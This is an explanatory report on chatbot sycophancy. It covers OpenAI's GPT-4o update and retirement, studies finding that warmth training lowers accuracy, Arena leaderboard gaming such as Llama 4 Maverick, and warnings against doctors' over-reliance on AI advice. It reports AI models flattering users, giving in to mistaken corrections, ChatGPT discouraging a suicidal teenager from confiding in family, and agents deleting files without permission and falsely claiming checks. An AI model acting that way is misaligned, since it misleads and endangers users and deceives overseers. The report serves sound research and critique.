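Suppose a user's claim shifts two models toward the user's answer by 1.5 points each. A model whose own answer led by 1 point switches to the user's answer, while a model whose answer led by 3 points doesn't. The second model gets a better sycophancy score, although the claim influenced both equally. A developer could improve the score by making a model less likely to change its answers in general, including when they are wrong.

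A model that resists users' corrections can keep wrong answers, because users are often right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), a study of open-weight models, warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable if it also stops the model from revising its answers for good reasons. A fair test would have to include users who correct a real mistake, and reward the model for accepting the correction.

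Tests on average prompts can also miss harm to a few people, as they did for the models that Williams and colleagues trained. This matters for ChatGPT because the worst reported cases involved a small share of its users. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, though the reporting does not establish that sycophancy caused each one.

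### A faulty weighting or a lasting pull

OpenAI attributes the problems with the April update to a mistake in how it combined rewards, and much of the evidence supports this. The company had trained earlier versions without provoking such a reaction, and GPT-5's lower scores suggest that the company could reduce sycophancy once it measured it. Reward models also do not always score agreement above correction. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, they scored the correction higher on most questions, and on those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers reduced sycophancy. In Anthropic's 2023 study, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers when researchers added a request for truthful answers to the text it read.

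A single faulty weight is less convincing as the whole explanation because GG came out a month before the April update added its new reward, and Altman still counted it among the sycophantic versions. OpenAI said in its first statement that it also taught its models with signals such as thumbs-up ratings as a general practice, so users' approval may have influenced earlier versions too. A mistake in one company's update cannot explain why GPT-4o endorsed users' conduct more often than human advisers did even before April, or why most of the other companies' models in the Stanford experiments did the same.

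Training on user approval may not account for all sycophancy either. Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training. The base models, which had not been trained on human ratings, already shifted towards a claim in the question, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every version with further training changed its answers more often, including versions trained only on example answers and not yet on preferences. The study used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from requests for advice about a business plan or a marriage, but the results suggest that dropping approval ratings altogether would not eliminate sycophancy.

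Better preference data might help. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a stable preference, because people make up an answer when a question forces them to. In their analysis, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the apparent taste for agreement could come from such made-up answers. But people do seem to have a real taste for agreement, judging by how many chose the agreeable chatbot after trying all three styles, and cleaner data would make that taste easier for a model to learn.

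The April update is therefore best understood as an unusually large error in a direction that ratings always favour to some degree. Developers can limit how far a model goes that way, but they have to do so again with each update, even when this lowers the numbers they use to measure success. Under the policy that OpenAI announced afterwards, the company would have had to reject HH even though users preferred it in the A/B test and returned to it most. Keeping to that policy is much harder than keeping a corrected weight in place, particularly after users protested at the loss of GPT-4o in August, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, and a "Code Orange" memo in October called for more daily users.

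## The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days because users protested, and withdrew it for good in February 2026. Between the two withdrawals, the company tried to give its newer models some of the warmth that users missed in GPT-4o. It could do that without also bringing back the flattery only if warmth can be separated from agreement, and experiments on that question have produced conflicting results.

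### From GPT-5's launch to the retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once. The change disrupted how some users worked, and others felt they had lost a companion. That Sunday, Altman said GPT-4o would return. He wrote that attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

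| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o |
| 10 August | Altman promised GPT-4o's return, which OpenAI limited to paying users |
| 27 September | OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen |
| October | Managers sent employees the "Code Orange" memo |
| 12 November | OpenAI released GPT-5.1 |
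| 11 December | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February | GPT-4o left ChatGPT |

In the January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". This feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. The company said that with those options in place, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

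*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this share could equal about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The #keep4o movement objects in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not have chosen GPT-4o. The objection has some force, because if one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. These people also had to select the old model on purpose, while a newer one appeared by default. They were a small minority either way, though the figure doesn't measure how much the model mattered to each of them.

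### What the protesters valued

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One person with a creative business called GPT-4o a partner and described its sudden removal as a "huge blow". Another did not care whether GPT-5 was smarter, since "a lot of smart people are assholes". Many resented having no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared Japanese and English comments, including one from a Japanese user who described the old model as "like a friend of my heart".

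Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to sort them. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count under two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style of conversation and quality of answers | 31% |
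| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Both studies describe a committed group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. Neither study covers people who missed GPT-4o but didn't join the protest, or people who were glad to see it go.

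The campaign also made an argument about disability, describing GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people. In its own survey of 604 users, 47% of those who used the model as an accessibility aid said their therapists viewed this positively. Because campaigners ran the survey and users reported their therapists' opinions second-hand, it can't establish a clinical benefit, but it does show that some users had a more specific need than praise. The campaign is less reliable on other people's research. It claims that Lai's study established a neurological form of bereavement, but Lai analysed posts and took no brain measurements.

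The campaign rejects the description of GPT-4o as excessively flattering. Its members may sincerely believe this and still have been flattered a great deal, since people in the Stanford experiments seldom noticed that the agreeable chatbot was biased. Neither set of posts can settle the matter, because a person who writes that GPT-4o understood them might mean that it grasped what they said or that it took their side.

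### Usage as a goal

In early 2023, OpenAI began to track closely how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial inside the company, where success had meant impressing people with a demonstration.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

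The number of people who still chose GPT-4o in January was about a fiftieth of that increase, so keeping them could have done little to help meet the target. If warmth mattered commercially, it was because of the far larger number of people who used whatever model ChatGPT gave them.

The memo measures daily users rather than hours or revenue. Subscribers pay the same fee however long they talk, so a company that relies on subscriptions mainly needs them not to cancel. Advertising would add a reason to lengthen conversations, because longer ones offer more chances to show advertisements. A high return rate helps with both subscriptions and advertising. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as having to justify its valuation to investors by continually raising the number of people who use ChatGPT and pay for it. Their evidence ends in November 2025 and does not establish OpenAI's aims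 in 2026. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI says it wants to concentrate on the models most people use, and mentions no target for subscriptions, advertising or return visits.

Other companies also want their chatbots to be warm. Anthropic has written about maintaining a warm relationship with users, and the companion apps Replika and Character.ai offer friendship and romance. These aims concern a chatbot's character and don't show how often a company expects users to return or how much revenue it expects. The link between attachment and payment is clearer at Replika. When the app began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions in order to manage their depression and anxiety.

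OpenAI's actions are better documented than its motives. The company says complaints about lost warmth shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to the reporting, managers also wanted more daily users and thought the safer model was failing to connect with users. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 within weeks of the memo, so it is reasonable to infer that it made its models warmer partly to raise usage. But a simple wish to satisfy customers would also explain the change.

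The campaign also alleges that OpenAI was already planning to remove GPT-4o when it promised in October to keep it, and that it made the promise to retain subscribers through the holidays. Its evidence is the order of events. By its account, Altman said on 29 October that there were no plans to retire the model, and three months later OpenAI gave 15 days' notice. These events are consistent with either deception or a change of plan. OpenAI also made some decisions that worked against engagement, such as moving emotional conversations to other models against users' wishes and retiring a model whose remaining users were unusually devoted to it.

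### OpenAI's case and the reported harms

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It also argues for "treating adults like adults". A single default tone has to serve both someone drafting a novel and someone checking a contract, and an adult can judge better than a company which tone suits the occasion. Adjustable styles also let OpenAI avoid imposing one group's taste on everyone. Alongside this freedom, the company uses software to estimate whether a user is under 18.

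Critics answer that the people most drawn to a validating chatbot may be the most vulnerable to harm from it. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August. By late November, the company faced five wrongful-death suits, and the article reports no verdict in any of them. The reporters also found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died. The lawsuits' claims are allegations, and some of the crises may have begun before the conversations, but the cases are too serious for a high return rate alone to count as good news.

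OpenAI's own research supports this. The company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so this does not establish that heavy use harmed them. Still, the customers who rank highest by usage include many who are doing badly.

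OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some mental health professionals think this understates the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

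The newer model seems to have been safer for such people. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it gave paying users back a model that was worse at detecting these problems. The rerouting of emotional conversations in September reduced that risk, but it was one of the changes that protesters resented most.

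### Training models to be warm

OpenAI's compromise, a newer, safer model with a warmer manner, rests on the assumption that a company can change a model's manner without changing its answers. In their *Nature* paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that assumption on GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

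They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite its 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm versions had higher error rates on all four, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The originals had error rates between 4% and 35%. For some questions, the researchers also added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling or a mistaken belief.

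| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which can only describe the worse cases. The warm models lost the most accuracy with sad or mistaken users, who most need an accurate answer.

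Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warm replies were also shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average increase in the warm models' error rates from 7.4 points to 7.0.

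This is good evidence that the warm rewriting caused the damage, but weaker evidence that friendliness itself did, because the style the researchers call warm included validating language as well as empathy and informality. The models may have learned to validate people's claims along with their feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that other ways of making a model warm might not have the same effect, and suggest training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

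### A reply with a different control

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that warmth was not the root cause. A cold rewrite also changes the tone, so they wanted a comparison with the unaltered conversations. They rebuilt the data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on the original replies or on warm rewrites. The averages below come from their scores on three question sets that both studies used.

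| Average score on misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine | Before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

The models lost about six points on average with both the original and the warm replies, so the warm style can't account for all of the loss. Shi and colleagues attribute most of it to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions.

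Their result probably explains part of what happens in small models. In the *Nature* study, warm training made all five models less accurate on the four main sets of questions, but only the smallest also scored lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The comparison is still less damaging to that study than it looks. The original replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, and imitating them could make a newer model worse whatever their tone. Two of the three question sets were multiple-choice, which leaves little room for tone to affect an answer, and the larger warm models in the *Nature* study had also kept their scores on MMLU. The reply's main test of sycophancy could not have shown much of an increase either, since the three models already sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time before any training.

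A further experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that uniform warmth does have a drawback. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and wrote two replies to each. One was always warm, and the other had a tone chosen for the subject: direct for mathematics, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. With these data, the always-warm Llama model kept its scores on all three question sets in the table above. But its score fell from 50% to 27% on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

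| Honesty under pressure | Before training | Always warm | Tone chosen by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Both versions were trained on the same questions, so a mismatch between training and test questions cannot explain why the always-warm version did worse every time. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. A model can become warmer without losing factual knowledge, but one that is warm about everything seems more likely to give in when a user pressures it.

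### Warmth without more agreement

A chatbot can be warm and still disagree with the user. *FIGS* (2026), a study of how to measure sycophancy, gives the example of a recruiter who had led a candidate to expect a job that then fell through. A sympathetic reply acknowledges the awkward position and says the recruiter meant no harm, then tells them to admit the mistake to the candidate. The study compared pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reached a sound conclusion and the other just endorsed the user. ELEPHANT, an established measure of sycophancy, flagged 100% of the sound replies and 96% of the endorsing ones. A developer who relied on such a measure could make a chatbot colder and believe it had become more honest.

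Getting a model to write such replies consistently is harder. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested thirteen models playing characters with more or less agreeable personalities. In nine of them, the more agreeable characters gave more sycophantic answers, while GPT-OSS 20B showed a moderate tendency in the opposite direction. When Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small model mainly for empathy, it became more empathetic and slightly more sycophantic, and it got worse at recalling facts. That was one training run, but it resembles what would happen if a company rewarded replies that made people feel understood. Feeling understood was the main reason people gave for preferring the agreeable chatbot in the earlier experiments on personal advice.

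These findings matter for the settings OpenAI now offers, where a control for warmth could work through training or hidden instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues tried instructions on three models and found smaller, less consistent losses of accuracy than with training, though one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Shi and colleagues found that an instruction to be warm throughout reduced GPT-4o mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best score of the eight they tried, but under every instruction the model still sided with the user at least 89% of the time on the sycophancy test.

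Letting adults choose a chatbot's tone is easier to defend if the choice affects only the tone. OpenAI's announcement describes the controls but doesn't give accuracy or sycophancy scores for each setting. A user who turns up the warmth can't tell from the conversation whether the chatbot has also become more likely to agree with a mistake.

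## Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes

The website Arena runs a public comparison similar to OpenAI's private A/B test of the April update, but with models from most major developers. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now a company. Because developers want to rank highly on the site, they have a reason to build whatever its visitors vote for.

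### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled only A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can send as many further messages as they like before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers as bad. The site chooses the models and hides their names until after the vote, so visitors can't favour a developer they like.

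A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do, but stretches the scores onto a scale like the one used in chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If model A's score is 100 points higher than model B's, A is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of the votes between them, so B still wins more than a third. With a 10-point lead, A is expected to win only 51%. Models several places apart on the leaderboard can therefore be almost equally popular if their scores are this close.

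### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. A version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed that this was the model Meta had released. They soon noticed that the downloadable model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen on the leaderboard.

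LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in these contests, with frequent emoticons. Meta said it had "optimized for conversationality" and often tried several variants of a model.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In partial defence of Meta, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not said that the result came from a different model from the one it was giving away.

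LMArena apologised, updated its policies with the stated aim of fair and reproducible evaluations, and tested the released version. That version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews.

The drop shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for voters, though the two versions may have differed in more than style. Voters may have enjoyed the experimental version more, so their votes were not necessarily wrong. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a version that voters liked much less.

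### Holding style equal

LMArena already had a way to estimate how much style contributed to a score. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, examined why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low (*Does style matter?*, 2024). Partly, this was because voters liked long, formatted responses.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the correction, which they call style control. They add four terms to the vote model, for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. With length alone, it becomes

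$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length of A} - \text{length of B}}{\text{length of A} + \text{length of B}}$$

Here β is a model's strength with length held equal, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Both are estimated from the same votes. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes it relative, so 20 extra words give a *z* of 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 words, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500.

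To see how the correction changes a score, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are always twice as long as B's, so *z* is 0.33. If γ were 1, length would account for 58 of the 70 points. With answers of equal length, A would lead by 12 points and win about 52% of votes.

In the real data, length had by far the largest effect of the four features, and formatting mattered much less. When Li and colleagues held all four equal, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and the Llama model rose to third.

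Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can remove too much. A model that works through a problem step by step may write a longer and better answer, and vote data alone can't fully separate the effect of length from that of quality. They wanted to run randomised trials for that reason.

Style control also changes only the published score. A developer that trains on the votes still trains on voters' taste for length unless it makes its own correction. *From Lists to Emojis* warns that models can exploit a preference for lists, bold text and emojis to climb Chatbot Arena. It also finds that training data could introduce a significant bias even when less than 1% of the examples are biased.

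### Tone, truth and agreement

Correcting for length and formatting can miss flattery, because a flattering answer can be short and plain. In 2025, Arena extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone. A Google model sorted responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same rate at which a model with a 100-point lead beats its opponent. Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Maverick's fall makes it more likely that style contributed to its second place.

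Models that write cheerfully may also write better answers, so the 64% doesn't mean that cheerfulness alone is worth 100 points. A response's tone also depends on the request. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to "roast" them.

In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Software extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average estimate wins the factual comparison, which counts for 25% of the combined score by default.

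If only one model makes claims, it ties the factual comparison when they are true overall and loses it when they are false. A model that declines to answer therefore never loses this comparison, unlike on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised. It would still tend to lose users' votes, which make up the other 75% of the score.

Arena checked more than two million claims in models' answers. In ordinary text conversations, models made about five claims per answer, and 87% were true. On those averages, every three answers would contain about two false claims. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as factuality counted for more, and Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores from votes and their scores for factuality. The default ranking leaves out the factuality correction, which visitors have to switch on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings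 in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains.

None of these corrections measures how often a model agrees with the user. The tone labels come closest, but a model can endorse or oppose a bad decision in any tone. The fact-checking skips opinions, which excludes most judgments about a quarrel. It also doesn't account for how confidently a model words a claim, so voters' dislike of hedging still affects the other three-quarters of the score.

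Arena (2026) found that agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, sometimes push back against users but rarely hold their ground. It called this "bluster" but did not include it among the five signals in its first agent ranking. One of those signals was whether users accepted the agent's response to a correction, so an agent that obeyed a mistaken correction could score well on it.

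The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced in October 2026, covers other misconduct, such as deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have made checks. A model could avoid all these serious failures and still praise a bad business plan.

### Private versions and published scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on about two million contests between 243 models. It identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the main leaderboard in the lead-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had 10 private versions between January and March 2025. The developers could see how each version did and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

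Choosing the highest score among several versions of a model raises the expected result even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on chance. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

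LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. They did, so the site had not measured a real difference between the copies. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score, 1069, would still have gained 17 points and several places by luck.

The size of the advantage is less certain. In describing their simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The first figure therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and the simulated gain depends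 heavily on that choice. LMArena estimates that 50 tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

New votes correct for luck, but not for a real difference in how much voters like each version. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions and one is more flattering than the rest. If voters like flattery, that version will win, and its score will hold up however many people vote. LMArena says that a substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best one. But on a site that ranks by votes, "best" means most popular, and private testing lets a developer look for its most popular version before releasing any.

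The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no academic lab using it. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit versions if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. This reply weakens the charge of secrecy, although smaller developers may still not know how to use the policy.

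Developers who take part can also collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. To test the effect of training on such data, they trained versions of a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, while the version trained on none won 23.5%. The Arena data led to little improvement on other tasks.

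LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain in human votes. Arena's later work provides some evidence of such a gain, at least for images. In October 2026, it reported that training on five million votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria, had lifted an image model to second place on its live leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. LMArena's preliminary plans included neither. It promised to mark retired models and to state that every developer may test several versions. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but a developer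 could still choose the version that voters like most.

### The ranking as a business

The project became a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). In October 2026, it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors and reports that annualised revenue had reached $100 million in June.

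Much of LMArena's business comes from the companies it ranks. In its January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) said it sold evaluation services to AI labs and other businesses, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI used its evaluations to improve their models, including for "user preferences". These sales give LMArena a financial interest in developers caring about votes, and the evaluations give developers more detail about what voters like. This doesn't show that a customer can buy a higher rank.

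By late 2026, Arena had separate rankings for text, search, images, video and agents. Its *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covers 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it by 107 points, but that lead can't be converted into a share of votes, because Arena ranks agents by what happens during their sessions instead of by paired comparisons.

In June 2026, The Next Web still called Arena the de facto scorecard for leading models, but developers also advertise other scores. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic and Google both cite the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a competing scorecard. OpenAI cited the same index when it launched GPT-5.6, along with a test of long professional tasks. These examples show that Arena has serious competition at launches, but not that developers have stopped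 citing it.

### What votes capture that fixed tests miss

Singh and colleagues make a good case for live votes despite their criticisms. Multiple-choice exams poorly represent the open-ended requests people make of chatbots. Arena's visitors ask new questions every day and try uses that a model's developers hadn't thought of. Visitors also know what they wanted, so they can vote against an answer that is correct but misses the point, or that puts the useful part after three pages of background. Headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, so some of what style control removes is real quality.

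AI judges are cheaper than people, but they also have biases. Arena reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Arena has an interest in that finding because it sells human votes.

Visitors judge answers to their own questions, as did the ChatGPT users whose thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used in training, and may favour an answer that repeats their own mistake. Seeing two answers side by side protects them somewhat better than seeing one, because a contradiction shows them that one answer may be wrong. But they still have to work out which one, and they usually vote before acting on the advice.

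Asking voters to rate accuracy separately may not help much. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring several qualities separately significantly improved AI judges' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

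## Attempts to make users check: warnings, friction, explanations and legal duties

Arena's visitors usually vote before checking an answer, and people who use chatbots for work or advice often act before checking one. Designers have tried to change this by warning users, slowing them down, or showing them reasons and sources. Legislators and courts have tried making people responsible for checking. It is difficult for any of these measures to make people reject more wrong answers without also making them reject right ones.

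### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors planted in the model's advice lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, although all of them had taken a course on chatbots. The same group (Qazi and colleagues) then tested whether a warning beside the advice would help. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

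Half of the design was a general warning. Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the panel. The other half was a coloured signal for each case, which the trial's registration explains. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
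- orange if it was above that level but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%.

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 60%, 70% and 65% would produce a red light, and ratings of 85%, 90% and 95% would produce an orange one.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is a little over half the size of the drop in scores that the planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

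The 7.6 points are an average over cases split evenly between wrong and right advice, and scores on the two kinds of case could have moved in opposite directions. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was right, they added about 15 points when it was wrong. If they made physicians doubt good advice and lowered their scores on those cases by 5 points, they added about 20 points on the others. In a clinic where the chatbot is wrong in, say, 5% of cases, the first pattern would raise the average score by 0.8 points, and the second would lower it by 3.7. Doubting the advice helps far more in a trial where half of it is wrong than in ordinary practice.

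The trial also can't show which part of the warning worked, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The coloured signal is more promising, since only a signal that varies from case to case could help people tell good advice from bad.

### When the signal is wrong

The coloured signal probably worked better in the trial than it would in practice, because the models rating the advice were judging errors that the researchers had planted. When ChatGPT makes a real mistake, other models trained on similar text may be prone to the same mistake and rate the advice highly. The physician would then see a reassuring colour beside a wrong diagnosis. Leng and colleagues also found that models trained on human preferences tend to attach high confidence to most of their answers, so an orange light might appear so often that physicians stopped noticing it.

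An experiment on fact-checking suggests that people rely more on an AI's verdict when its stated certainty is high, even if that certainty is unrelated to accuracy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowd workers eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. The researchers balanced the claims so that the AI was right as often when its certainty was low as when it was high. Participants still used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, compared with 47% when it was below. They did so even though they could open the underlying evidence with a click, and most opened it.

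It was reasonable for participants to pay attention to the percentages, because nobody had told them the numbers were uninformative, and in most products such numbers would be informative. But this also means that a faulty warning system makes people accept errors it has marked as safe and reject right answers it has marked as doubtful.

### Making people think before they see the answer

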